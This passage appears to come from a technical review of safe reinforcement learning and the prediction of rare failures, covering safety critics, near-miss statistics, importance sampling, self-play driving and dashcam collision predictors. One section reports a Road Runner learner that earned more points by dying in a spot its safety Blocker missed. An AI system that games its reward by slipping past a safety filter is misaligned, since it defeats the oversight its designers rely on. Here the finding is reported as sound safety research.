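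The paper also proves a bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γM/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate of risk, and δ limits how far one update can change the policy. M is the largest change in risk in any state from taking the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's. The bound is lower when the critic overestimates risk more and when updates change the policy less.

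The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the last term about 1,400 times M. If M is 0.01, this term is 14, and the critic must overestimate by an average of 0.14 to cancel it. With the paper's worst-case value of 2 for M, the average overestimate would have to be 28, but the scores can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only if each update changes the risk very little in every state.

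Another theorem shows that if the designer lowers the limit χ over time in proportion to 1/√t, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of training. Quadrupling the training then at most doubles the bound on failures. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, so it is of little use for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

The five test tasks were all simulated:

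- **Point and car navigation.** In two tasks, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. A counter started at 25 and fell by one for every step inside a trap, and failure came when it reached zero.
- **Pushing a block.** A robot arm had to push an upright block to a goal without toppling it. In a separate task, it had to keep a block within a marked area.
- **Walking.** A four-legged Laikago robot had to walk as fast as possible without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand still.

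The paper reports up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task performance. Each result comes from four training runs. Two of the other methods also eventually reached almost zero failures, but the conservative critic did so much earlier, which is its main benefit if each failure damages a robot.

The controller still failed quite often early in training, even with the limit set to zero. The critic was inaccurate at first, and with only a yes-or-no failure signal, it needed some failures to learn from. Failure rates usually fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. In the car task, starting with 1,000 states that people had labelled safe or unsafe reduced the number of failures.

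### A critic for falling robots

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a similar defence against forgetting on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. A critic estimates the probability that the robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. The method keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe one. Without a correction for this sampling, the critic will tend to overestimate the risk of failure.

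An unsafe example n steps before a fall has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because labels further from the fall are less certain. At 25 steps, the weight is 0.28. Five networks make separate predictions, and the critic averages the two most pessimistic.

A safety filter then changes the proposed action by the smallest amount that keeps the predicted safety from falling too quickly. The method also penalises the policy for differences between its proposals and the filtered actions, so it learns to need fewer corrections. When the five networks disagree, the filter allows larger violations of its safety condition, whereas Seo and colleagues' approach treats disagreement as a sign of danger. Using the pessimistic predictions partly compensates for this leniency.

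Ju and colleagues trained their critic on flat ground, then doubled the strength of the random pushes and tested the robot on both flat and uneven ground. They compared the critic with their own implementation of SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots.

| Test | Ju and colleagues' critic | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time, flat ground | 30 steps (0.60 s) | 12 steps (0.24 s) |
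| Average lead time, uneven ground | 25 steps (0.50 s) | 17 steps (0.34 s) |
| Missed failures, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed failures, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The new critic warned earlier and missed fewer failures, but it raised almost five times as many false alarms. The lead times cover only the failures each predictor detected. The error rates warrant some caution because they don't match the 62% accuracy that Ju and colleagues report on flat ground. With 8.0% missed failures and 7.4% false alarms, accuracy should be at least 84%.

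When each predictor controlled a safety filter, the new critic kept the robot upright more often under external pushes, especially on uneven ground. The two did about equally well when random noise disturbed the robot's actions. A longer lead time may explain the difference under pushes, but the experiment doesn't show how many warnings came before a fall became unavoidable.

### When caution prevents learning

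A controller that overestimates a risk may never correct its estimate, because it avoids the states that would reveal the mistake. If a critic wrongly rates every speed above 10 m/s as dangerous, the car never drives at 20 m/s and never collects data showing that it can stop from that speed. An accident can reveal the opposite mistake, underestimating a risk.

The training rule in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* can reinforce such an error. It raises the scores of actions that the policy proposes and lowers those of recorded actions, but rejected actions are never recorded. The paper warns that if the critic overestimates risk too much, no action will pass and the controller will stop acting. Limiting the search to 100 actions and then taking the least risky one allows data collection to continue, but breaks the safety guarantee early in training. Changing α from 0.05 to 5 made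 almost no difference to the results, so excessive caution does not seem to have been a serious problem in these tasks.

Xu and colleagues reward their controller for exploring situations that its learned models predict poorly, but reduce this reward where the estimated danger is high. They multiply it by (1 − B)ᵅ, where B is the estimated probability of catastrophe and the exponent α sets how sharply the reward falls as B rises. If B is 0.9 in a harmless state, the controller receives only 10% of the exploration reward with α at 1, and 1% with α at 2. It therefore gets little reward for collecting the data that would correct B.

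Looking further ahead can also make a controller too cautious. Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With the shortest horizon, the filter missed dangers that developed over several steps. With the longest, it intervened more often, which lowered the robot's return and sometimes its success rate. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. In another test, a version of the critic that relied on an inaccurate model of the robot predicted a sharp drop in safety when the next state was in fact almost safe, and the filter made unnecessary corrections.

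Sanchez and colleagues directly varied how cautious the controller was in their street simulation. Their method compares the controller's recent movements with 38 recorded approaches to danger and applies a penalty when the similarity exceeds a threshold. They conclude that a low threshold keeps the controller safer but limits what it can achieve. The evidence for this is weak, because the controller did not survive longest at the most cautious setting. Episodes averaged 129, 135 and 108 steps at thresholds of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95. Average task reward was almost zero at every threshold.

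A controller can correct an overestimate of risk from its own experience only by trying some actions that may be dangerous. The learners built by Srinivasan and colleagues and by Heim and colleagues do this deliberately.

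## Obtaining more failure examples without more accidents

A controller that rarely fails has few failures to learn from, but its designers can get more examples by recording near misses, labeling the moments when a person stepped in, deliberately crashing cheap machines, or simulating failures. These sources supply many more examples than accidents do, but each gives a somewhat distorted picture of how accidents happen.

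### Near misses

Engineers often measure near misses by time-to-collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach. A car moving at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle 35 metres away has a time-to-collision of 1.75 seconds. An encounter counts as a near miss if its lowest time-to-collision falls below some threshold.

No single time-to-collision threshold suits every speed. The braking car can no longer stop once its time-to-collision falls below 0.83 seconds at 10 m/s, 1.67 seconds at 20 m/s or 3.33 seconds at 40 m/s. A threshold of 1.67 seconds therefore flags the slowest car at twice the distance it needs to stop, and the fastest at only half the distance it needs. The deceleration required to stop, v²/2d for a car at distance d, avoids this problem because it equals 6 m/s² at the boundary for every speed. But an engineer has to know how well the brakes work to choose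 that threshold. Time-to-collision also misses some dangers. It is infinite for a car two metres behind another at the same speed, although the driver couldn't react in time if the car in front braked.

The choice of measure also affects which failures a learner sees. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested driving software on a simulated highway and ranked the runs by their lowest time-to-collision. They measured this time from the centre of the car and stopped each run when the car's body touched something. Cars are longer than they are wide, so another vehicle gets closer to the centre in a sideswipe than in a front or rear collision. The runs ranked most dangerous therefore included many sideswipes.

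### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Traffic researchers also use near misses to estimate how often crashes will happen, with a branch of statistics called extreme value theory. Let Y be the amount by which an encounter's time-to-collision falls below the threshold. For a wide range of distributions, as the threshold becomes stricter, the share of near misses that go at least y further approaches

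P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail stops at a finite limit, and when ξ is positive, extreme events are more common than under the exponential.

Suppose that in a million kilometres a fleet records 1,000 encounters with a time-to-collision below one second, and that σ is 0.1 seconds. A crash corresponds to y = 1 second.

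| Shape ξ | Predicted distance per crash |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | about 1 billion km |
| 0 | 22 million km |
| 0.05 | 3.3 million km |

Even with 1,000 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03, too large to rule out any of these three values. The fleet's crash rate could therefore be as high as one in 3 million kilometres or as low as one in a billion.

O'Kelly and colleagues published figures that can be used to check this kind of extrapolation. They simulated 1.3 million runs and counted how often the time-to-collision fell below several thresholds. The last column below shows an exponential tail extrapolated from the first two counts.

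| Time-to-collision below | Observed, per million runs | Exponential extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | 1,860 | (fitted) |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 | (fitted) |
| 0.15 s | 81 | 348 |
| 0.14 s | 12 | 249 |

At 0.14 seconds, the extrapolation is too high by a factor of 20, probably because each run stops on contact, so the time-to-collision can't fall much further. A negative ξ can describe a tail that ends this way, but there is little sign in the counts at 0.19 and 0.20 seconds that the tail is about to end.

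All such extrapolation assumes that crashes are a more extreme version of near misses, with the same causes. Suppose most near misses come from drivers who brake a little late, while most crashes come from drivers who have fallen asleep. Sleeping drivers don't brake at all, so they rarely produce near misses. A statistician could describe late braking perfectly and still greatly underestimate the number of crashes. A predictor trained on the same near misses would learn to recognise late braking but might never recognise a sleeping driver.

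### Human interventions as labels

When a person takes control from a machine to prevent an accident, the takeover can be used as a label for danger. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine used such labels in *LaND* (2020) to train a robot that travels along pavements. A person followed the robot and took over when it was about to fail, for example by leaving the pavement. A network learned to predict whether a takeover (also called a disengagement) would follow, given the camera image and a planned sequence of actions. The robot then chose plans unlikely to lead to one.

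These labels usually have a much shorter lag than a failure signal, because a supervisor steps in soon after the decision that caused the danger. But they record the supervisor's judgement, and nobody finds out what would have happened without the intervention. If a nervous supervisor always brakes 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the learner will place the boundary at 50 metres, although the car could have waited until 33.3 metres. If a supervisor reacts at 30 metres, the intervention comes too late to prevent the crash.

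A supervisor can also check every action before the machine takes it. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a program stores each combination of state and action that a person has blocked, so that it can repeat the block without the person. This works if few combinations are catastrophic. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so the program would have to generalise from the blocks it has stored.

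In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a network, the Blocker, to do this generalising and tested it on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and penalised the learner for proposing them. The Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The researchers set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, so it also blocked some actions unnecessarily.

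In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. The learners in both games had no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still one death every 10,000 frames.

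Road Runner was harder partly because the learner could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to its level without blocking. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A learner that earns more by getting past a safety filter will tend to find the filter's errors, even if only by chance.

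The Pong Blocker transferred to other learners, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It had to stay in place permanently because the original learner still proposed a catastrophic action about once in 100 games, long after mastering Pong. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues turned off learning and made the policy always choose its most probable action. They took this as strong evidence that the learner was forgetting.

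Saunders and colleagues also chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. They didn't count losing a point in Pong as a catastrophe, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiment therefore tests learning from rare failures much more than from late ones. For the braking car, a supervisor who can recognise a collision only when it is imminent would step in well after 33.3 metres.

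The amount of human time depends on how often the learner tries something catastrophic:

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to check one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the learner had improved, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the learner had been that good from the start, labelling would have taken 110 days. Since ρ is one divided by the probability of a catastrophic attempt per step, a supervisor faces the same 1/p limit as a learner that waits for accidents. Labels are cheapest while the learner is still incompetent.

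A
machine can reduce the watching a person has to do by stopping itself to ask for help. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, trained a network to distinguish a robot's actions from those of a human expert. When several consecutive actions look unlike the expert's, the robot stops and asks whether it is about to fail. The system then requires a longer run of suspicious actions if the person says no, and a shorter one if the person ever has to stop the robot without a warning. The person still has to notice the failures that the network misses, and stopping to ask works only for slow tasks, not for a car moving at 20 m/s.

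### Crashing on purpose

If a machine is cheap and harmless enough, its designers can let it crash. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a small drone to fly into objects and crashed it 11,500 times. They combined images from these crashes with examples of safe flight from the same trajectories and trained a network to steer. They report that the network avoided obstacles effectively, even in very cluttered surroundings with moving people.

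This approach directly raises the failure probability p. A drone that flies until it hits something has a failure probability close to 1 per flight, so 11,500 flights yield about 11,500 crashes. At a failure probability of one in a million, the same number of crashes would take 11.5 billion flights. Each flight also supplies both safe and failure examples in the same room and light, so the network can't tell them apart by recognising the room.

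The main appeal of this method is that the crashes are real. Gandhi and colleagues argue that simulators still differ greatly from the real world, particularly in what a camera sees. But their drone followed simple, unskilled paths, and a skilled drone at high speed will crash in other ways. The method also can't be used to study cars hitting pedestrians, because the crashes would injure or kill people.

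### Importance sampling

A simulator can make accidents common by making their causes common. A statistical correction called importance sampling then recovers the true failure probability.

Let f(x) be the probability of a simulated run x in realistic traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

p = Σ I(x) f(x)

where the sum covers all possible runs. Now suppose the simulator draws its runs from a more dangerous distribution g(x). Multiplying and dividing by g gives

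p = Σ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x)

This is the average of I(x) × w(x) over runs from the dangerous distribution g, with the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x). The weight makes each failure count less in proportion to how much more often the simulator produces it than f would. The estimate is correct on average as long as g gives some probability to every run that can end in failure.

Suppose the braking car crashes only if the driver is distracted and the brakes are weak, and each has an independent probability of 1 in 1,000. Then p is one in a million, and an estimate with a 10% relative error takes about 10⁸ ordinary runs. If the simulator instead gives each cause a probability of one half, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash has the weight

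w = (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004

In 100 runs, the simulator would produce about 25 crashes, giving an estimated crash probability of 25 × 0.000004/100, or one in a million, as it should be. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes only about 300 runs.

The best possible distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would be enough to find p. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They approximated it for a car that cuts in front of another, using only the speed of the car and the gap it left. They report needing about 10,000 times fewer samples than ordinary simulation.

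### Why the weights become unstable

The two causes in the example contribute one factor each to the weight. In a longer simulation, every random event contributes a factor, and the weight is the product of all the factors.

Suppose that a run has 250 steps and another driver swerves with a probability of 1% at each step. To cause more crashes, an engineer raises this to 10%. Every swerve now multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, and every step without one multiplies it by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. A typical run has 25 swerves, so its weight is

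0.1²⁵ × 1.1²²⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

while a run with three swerves has a weight of about 17 million. In realistic traffic, a run usually has only two or three swerves, so most real crashes probably involve few of them. The altered simulator almost never produces such a run. It produces thousands of crashes that hardly count, and the estimate is usually far too low. Very occasionally it produces a crash with few swerves, and the estimate jumps far too high.

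Smaller changes to the swerve probability increase the variance much less. With a probability of 2%, the average squared weight is about 3.6, compared with about 2 billion at 10%. But a 2% probability only doubles the number of swerves, so crashes become only a little more common. Liu and Feng cite this growth in variance as the reason most tests with importance sampling cover short stretches of driving with few other road users.

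### Searching for failures

O'Kelly and colleagues tried to find a good distribution automatically in a simulation with about 500 random quantities. Of these, 404 were weights in a neural network that drove the other cars, which the team had trained to imitate drivers recorded on a Californian highway. They used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of runs and selects the most dangerous, for example the worst 1%. It then shifts the distribution towards the conditions in those runs and repeats. After several rounds, the other cars boxed in the test car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

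The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary simulation. To keep the importance weights stable, the team let the average of each of the 404 network weights move by at most 0.01, which also limited how dangerous the traffic could become. Sarkar and Czarnecki's much larger speed-up isn't directly comparable, because their problem had two inputs and a different definition of danger, but a difference in this direction is expected from the mathematics.

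The speed-up also doesn't count the runs used by the search. In one test, the search took 500,000 runs, and a further 100,000 gave an estimate of 20 dangerous events per million with a standard error of 9. Ordinary simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. The search did better with a second driving program, which used camera images. It took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 more gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for ordinary simulation.

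An accurate safety critic would solve the problem of unstable weights. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, treat random disturbances as actions that an adversary chooses step by step. Let F(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and suppose that disturbance a always leads to state s′. The best adversary chooses a with probability

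g(a|s) = f(a|s) × F(s′)/F(s)

so it favours disturbances that are both likely and dangerous. The weight for one step is then F(s)/F(s′). Over a whole run, each F(s′) cancels with the F(s) of the next step, which leaves F at the start divided by F at the failure. The latter is 1, so every run has the weight p, however many steps it has.

In practice, the adversary has to learn F, and its errors compound over a run. If each step's factor is wrong by 5% in a random direction, the weight of a 250-step run will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2. Searches of this kind can also keep finding one type of failure and miss the rest. Corso and colleagues therefore combined several adversaries and tested the method on a controller that balances a pendulum.

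*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gets its failure examples from earlier, weaker versions of the same controller. The fully trained simulated humanoid rarely failed, but its earlier versions fell often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a network on those falls to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the final version in those conditions. They found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method depends on the final controller sharing some of the earlier versions' weaknesses, and it would have no examples of a weakness introduced by later training. The search also covers only a small set of conditions fixed at the start of each episode, which keeps the number of dimensions low.

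*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the surrounding cars in a simulation to provoke crashes with the car under test. It applies the same idea as Liu and Feng's variance theorem by removing the states that are not safety-critical from the training data and connecting the critical ones that remain. The surrounding cars behave normally most of the time and attack only at critical moments. Each normal step multiplies the weight by 1, so few factors can make the weight unstable, even over a long drive. The team reports that this made safety testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

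That speed-up applies to measuring the failure rate of a finished car. A designer can also train a controller on the crashes that such a search finds, but has to keep the weights. Without them, the controller will overestimate how often other drivers attack, and may not merge in ordinary traffic.

### Self-play at scale

Gigaflow, the self-play simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. Dangerous situations arise as these road users interact, so Gigaflow doesn't need to search for them. Its 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving are the strongest evidence against the claim that collisions are too rare to learn from.

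The worlds are simple, built from randomly stretched and flipped versions of eight maps that have 136 kilometres of road in total. The simulator rewards each driver for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalises it for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating harshly. It sets the weights of these terms randomly for each driver. A driver has access to its own weights but not to anyone else's, so it has to cope with cars that may or may not stop at a red light.

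Some skills took a long time to appear. In a test where several lanes narrow to one, cars in the far lane didn't merge reliably after 10¹⁰ steps, but every car succeeded after 10¹¹. The value function also learned to give low values to cars in dangerous situations, such as taking a corner too fast or approaching another vehicle at high relative speed. When the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead, the policy chose another route.

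Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks from other groups, and report that it beat the best specialised system on each. On nuPlan, which recreates scenes from recorded drives, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that broke traffic laws. On Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's cars, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

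The policy's own developers made these judgements, although they published videos of the incidents. A good human driver also avoids some collisions that would have been somebody else's fault. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the 44,097 Waymax scenarios add up to less than 4,410 kilometres. With five avoidable collisions, that is more than one per 900 kilometres, whereas the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents among copies of itself. Recorded scenes contain more interaction than an average kilometre of driving, and the benchmark's other cars sometimes behaved erratically. The lower figure therefore isn't an estimate of performance on the road, but it does show how much the result depends on who else is driving.

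Other work supports that concern. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies for up to 10¹¹ steps and tested them both among copies of themselves and among rule-based drivers. More training alone did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random reward weights produce policies that cope better. Policies trained only to maximise reward among themselves may also drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people, according to *SPACeR* (2025), which therefore adds a reward for behaving as a model of human drivers predicts.

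### Synthetic accident video

A predictor that takes dashcam video as input needs images, which Gigaflow doesn't produce. Researchers can search footage from dashcam fleets for real accidents or try to generate the images.

*World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model to generate new dashcam clips. A separate model first measured how often each kind of weather, lighting and road appeared in the existing videos, so that the new clips could match those proportions. The researchers then took locations from accident reports in Maryland, added simulated traffic to maps of the local roads, and used the world model to generate what a camera would see.

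The 300 generated clips that Guan and colleagues added all show normal driving. Their training set already contained about three accident videos for every normal one, although accidents are rare on the road, and they considered the visual signs of an accident too poorly understood to generate. With the extra clips, the average precision of several accident predictors rose by a mean of 2.5%, while the average warning time hardly changed. Performance fell when the team replaced 40% of the real normal clips in another dataset with generated ones. The generated videos were less sharp than real ones, and vehicles and buildings sometimes changed shape.

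This is evidence that synthetic video can help a predictor recognise safe driving, but not that it can replace recordings of accidents. The world model learned from a standard collection of driving recordings. If such recordings contain almost no crashes, a model trained on them has little data on how a car moves in the second before one. A predictor trained on generated crashes might learn to treat the generator's mistakes, such as a car that changes shape, as warning signs. Guan and colleagues leave generating realistic accidents to future work.

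### Failures the simulator does not contain

More simulated driving reduces random error, but it can't correct an inaccurate simulator. If every simulated car brakes at 6 m/s², the learner will still crash on a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², however many simulated collisions it trains on.

Designers can vary the braking force at random, as Gigaflow varies its drivers and adds noise to their movements. The learner then has to allow for poor brakes or recognise them from how the car responds. But designers can vary only the quantities they have thought of. *SHRED* (2026) points out that every road user in Gigaflow, including pedestrians, follows the same equations of motion, which describe a bicycle-like vehicle. These equations don't describe well a pedestrian who stops dead, steps backwards or falls over. *TerraZero* (2026) also notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps.

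People are particularly hard to simulate because they respond to the machine. Saunders and colleagues argue that nobody can accurately simulate how a person would change strategy when dealing with an AI system. If drivers learn that automated cars always give way, some will start cutting in front of them, and recordings from before those cars existed won't include this behavior.

A simulator of positions and speeds also leaves out camera errors. Rowe and colleagues report that their policies, trained on simulated camera images, drove robustly from real-world observations after a small amount of adaptation. But they tested the policies on benchmarks, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until those policies have been transferred from simulation to reality. Engineers still need real accidents and near misses to learn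 what their simulators leave out, and these events remain as rare as before.

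## How early collisions and plasma disruptions can be forecast

A warning is useful if it leaves time to act and false alarms are few enough that people still notice it. Two fields have enough records of real failures to test warnings on both criteria. One studies car collisions filmed by dashcams, and the other studies disruptions in fusion reactors, in which hot plasma suddenly escapes its magnetic confinement.

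### Lead time and false alarms

Average precision (AP) measures how well a predictor ranks dangerous clips above safe ones. It is calculated by going down the ranking from the highest score:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Pₙ is the precision at the nth threshold, and Rₙ is the recall, the share of dangerous clips found so far. If the ranking of four clips is crash, safe, crash, safe, precision is 1 at the first crash and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AP of 1, while a random ranking's AP is roughly the share of dangerous clips in the test set. An AP of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the clips are dangerous, but far better than chance if only one in a thousand is.

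Average precision (AP) doesn't measure how early a warning comes (its lead time) or how many false alarms a driver would hear per hour. Both depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose a risk score rises steadily before every crash, and ordinary driving sometimes raises it too, but rarely very high. Lowering the threshold would then give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

| Alarm threshold | Lead time | False alarms per hour |
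|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 s | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 s | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 s | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 s | 10 |

The coasting car needs more than 1.7 seconds of warning. Only the lowest threshold gives that much, but it also causes a false alarm every six minutes. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the lead time four times as long and false alarms 1,000 times as frequent.

An alarm can have a longer lead time than its competitors and still be useless. For example, if a device beeps at random, once every two seconds on average, its first beep in a ten-second recording that ends in a crash will come about eight seconds before the crash on average. The same device will also produce about 1,800 false alarms in an hour of safe driving.

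Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off between earlier warnings and fewer false alarms on CAP, a collection of accident videos. They counted an alarm as false if it came before human annotators saw a hazard, and they gave every missed crash a lead time of zero. Their predictor's average lead time was 1.59 seconds with no limit on false alarms, 0.86 seconds with the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, and 0.44 seconds with it limited to 1%.

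The stricter limit on false alarms reduced early detection by the largest proportion. With false-alarm rates up to 10%, the predictor caught an average of 67% of crashes from video ending at least half a second before impact, and 21% from video ending at least 1.5 seconds before. With rates up to 1%, these averages fell to 34% and 2%. The safe clips in this test lasted half a second, so an hour of video would contain 7,200 of them. A 1% rate could therefore mean up to 72 false alarms an hour, although errors in neighbouring clips would often merge into one alarm. Zhao and colleagues consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable.

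### Recording and labelling collisions

Much of the recent dashcam research uses recordings from Nexar, a dashcam company. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes a public set of 1,500 videos, each about 40 seconds long. The cameras save a recording when they sense hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these recordings, and the team sampled 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 normal drives from them. The team kept only events that involved another car or truck and a possible impact on the front of the filming car.

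Ten annotators marked the alert time, the moment when a driver should first have recognised the danger. The dataset uses the second-latest of the ten marks, which makes the warning period shorter than the median mark would. On average, the alert time comes 1.6 seconds before the event.

The test clips last about ten seconds and end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event. The test set includes a 1.0- or 1.5-second version only if the alert time came before the end of that clip, so predictors are never tested at 1.5 seconds on a collision that people could foresee only in the last second. Excluding these cases is reasonable when comparing predictors, but it overstates the share of all collisions that the predictors could foresee that early.

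Older datasets include any accident that the camera filmed. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) relabelled three of these datasets and found that the filming car was not involved in 92% of the accidents in DAD, 44% in DoTA and about 40% in DADA-2000. A predictor trained on all these accidents may give the same alarm for a crash two lanes away as for one straight ahead, even though the driver doesn't need to respond to the first.

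For the relabelled datasets, ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would have started to act, and the team took the median of their times. Across 726 collisions involving the filming car, the typical alert time was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. A human observer would have had less than 1.7 seconds' notice of about half of these collisions. That is too little time for the coasting car to stop from 20 m/s, although a slower car can stop in less time.

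### BADAS and its scores

Goldshmidt and colleagues at Nexar developed BADAS, a family of collision predictors. It starts from V-JEPA2, a network that learns from unlabelled video by predicting abstract features of hidden regions from the visible ones. The predictor takes 16 frames of dashcam video and returns the probability that the filming car will soon crash. In the team's tests, training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen video network gave an average precision of 0.71. Retraining the whole network on collisions raised it to 0.93.

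The labels follow the horizon method, and the team tried three horizons. Extending the horizon from 1 to 2 seconds raised the average lead time from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and recall from 90% to 96%, but precision fell from 79% to 74%. The team chose a 1.5-second horizon.

One version, BADAS-Open, was trained on the 1,500 public videos, and another, BADAS-1.0, on 40,000 private videos, half of which show collisions or near-collisions. The table compares BADAS-1.0 with UString, an earlier accident predictor. The second column also gives the AP that a random ranking would get.

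| Test set | Share of dangerous clips | AP of UString | AP of BADAS-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 4% | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Nexar | 50% | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| DADA-2000 | 66% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| DoTA | 89% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

UString's average precision (AP) ranges from 0.06 to 0.90 across the test sets but is close to chance on all of them. BADAS-1.0 is far above chance on Nexar's clips but only slightly above it on DoTA. Its result on DAD looks the most impressive but depends on 13 collisions.

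The comparison is also somewhat unfair to UString, which was built to anticipate any accident in view. And it doesn't test the main claim for BADAS, that it ignores other people's crashes, because the team removed those crashes from the test sets instead of keeping them as examples where the predictor should not raise an alarm.

Goldshmidt and colleagues also compared BADAS with a forward-collision warning system, which scored 0.58 on Nexar's clips. The system is an open-source project that detects objects and lanes and raises an alarm when an object is too close, although they describe it as representative of deployed camera-based technology. Commercial systems typically combine a camera with radar, so the result is weak evidence of how BADAS compares with the warning system in a new car.

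On Nexar's ten-second clips, the earlier predictors had the longest average lead times, 9.1 seconds for UString and 9.8 seconds for DSTA, against 3.9 seconds for BADAS-1.0. But UString and DSTA ranked the clips about as well as chance, so they were probably raising alarms almost from the first frame, like the random beeper.

### More data and fewer false alarms

Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, then used BADAS-1.0 to find training examples for its successor, BADAS-2.0. They ran it on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the high-scoring clips to human annotators. Clips in which the annotators found no danger became training examples of situations that look dangerous but aren't. The team also searched Nexar's archive for rare conditions such as snow, fog and animals on the road. They trained BADAS-2.0 on 178,500 labelled videos.

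On Nexar's test clips, AP rose only from 0.925 to 0.940, but the false-alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%. The lower false-alarm rate matters more to a driver. AP had little room to rise on a test set where half the clips are dangerous.

A rate of 4.6% is still high. The test used one two-second window from each clip, and an hour contains 1,800 such windows. If ordinary driving resembled the safe clips and each error caused a separate alarm, a driver would hear about 83 false alarms an hour. Almost all alarms would be false because collisions are rare. The real number of false alarms should be much lower, because Nexar's cameras recorded even the safe clips after hard braking or sudden acceleration. Finding out how much lower would require a test on long stretches of ordinary driving.

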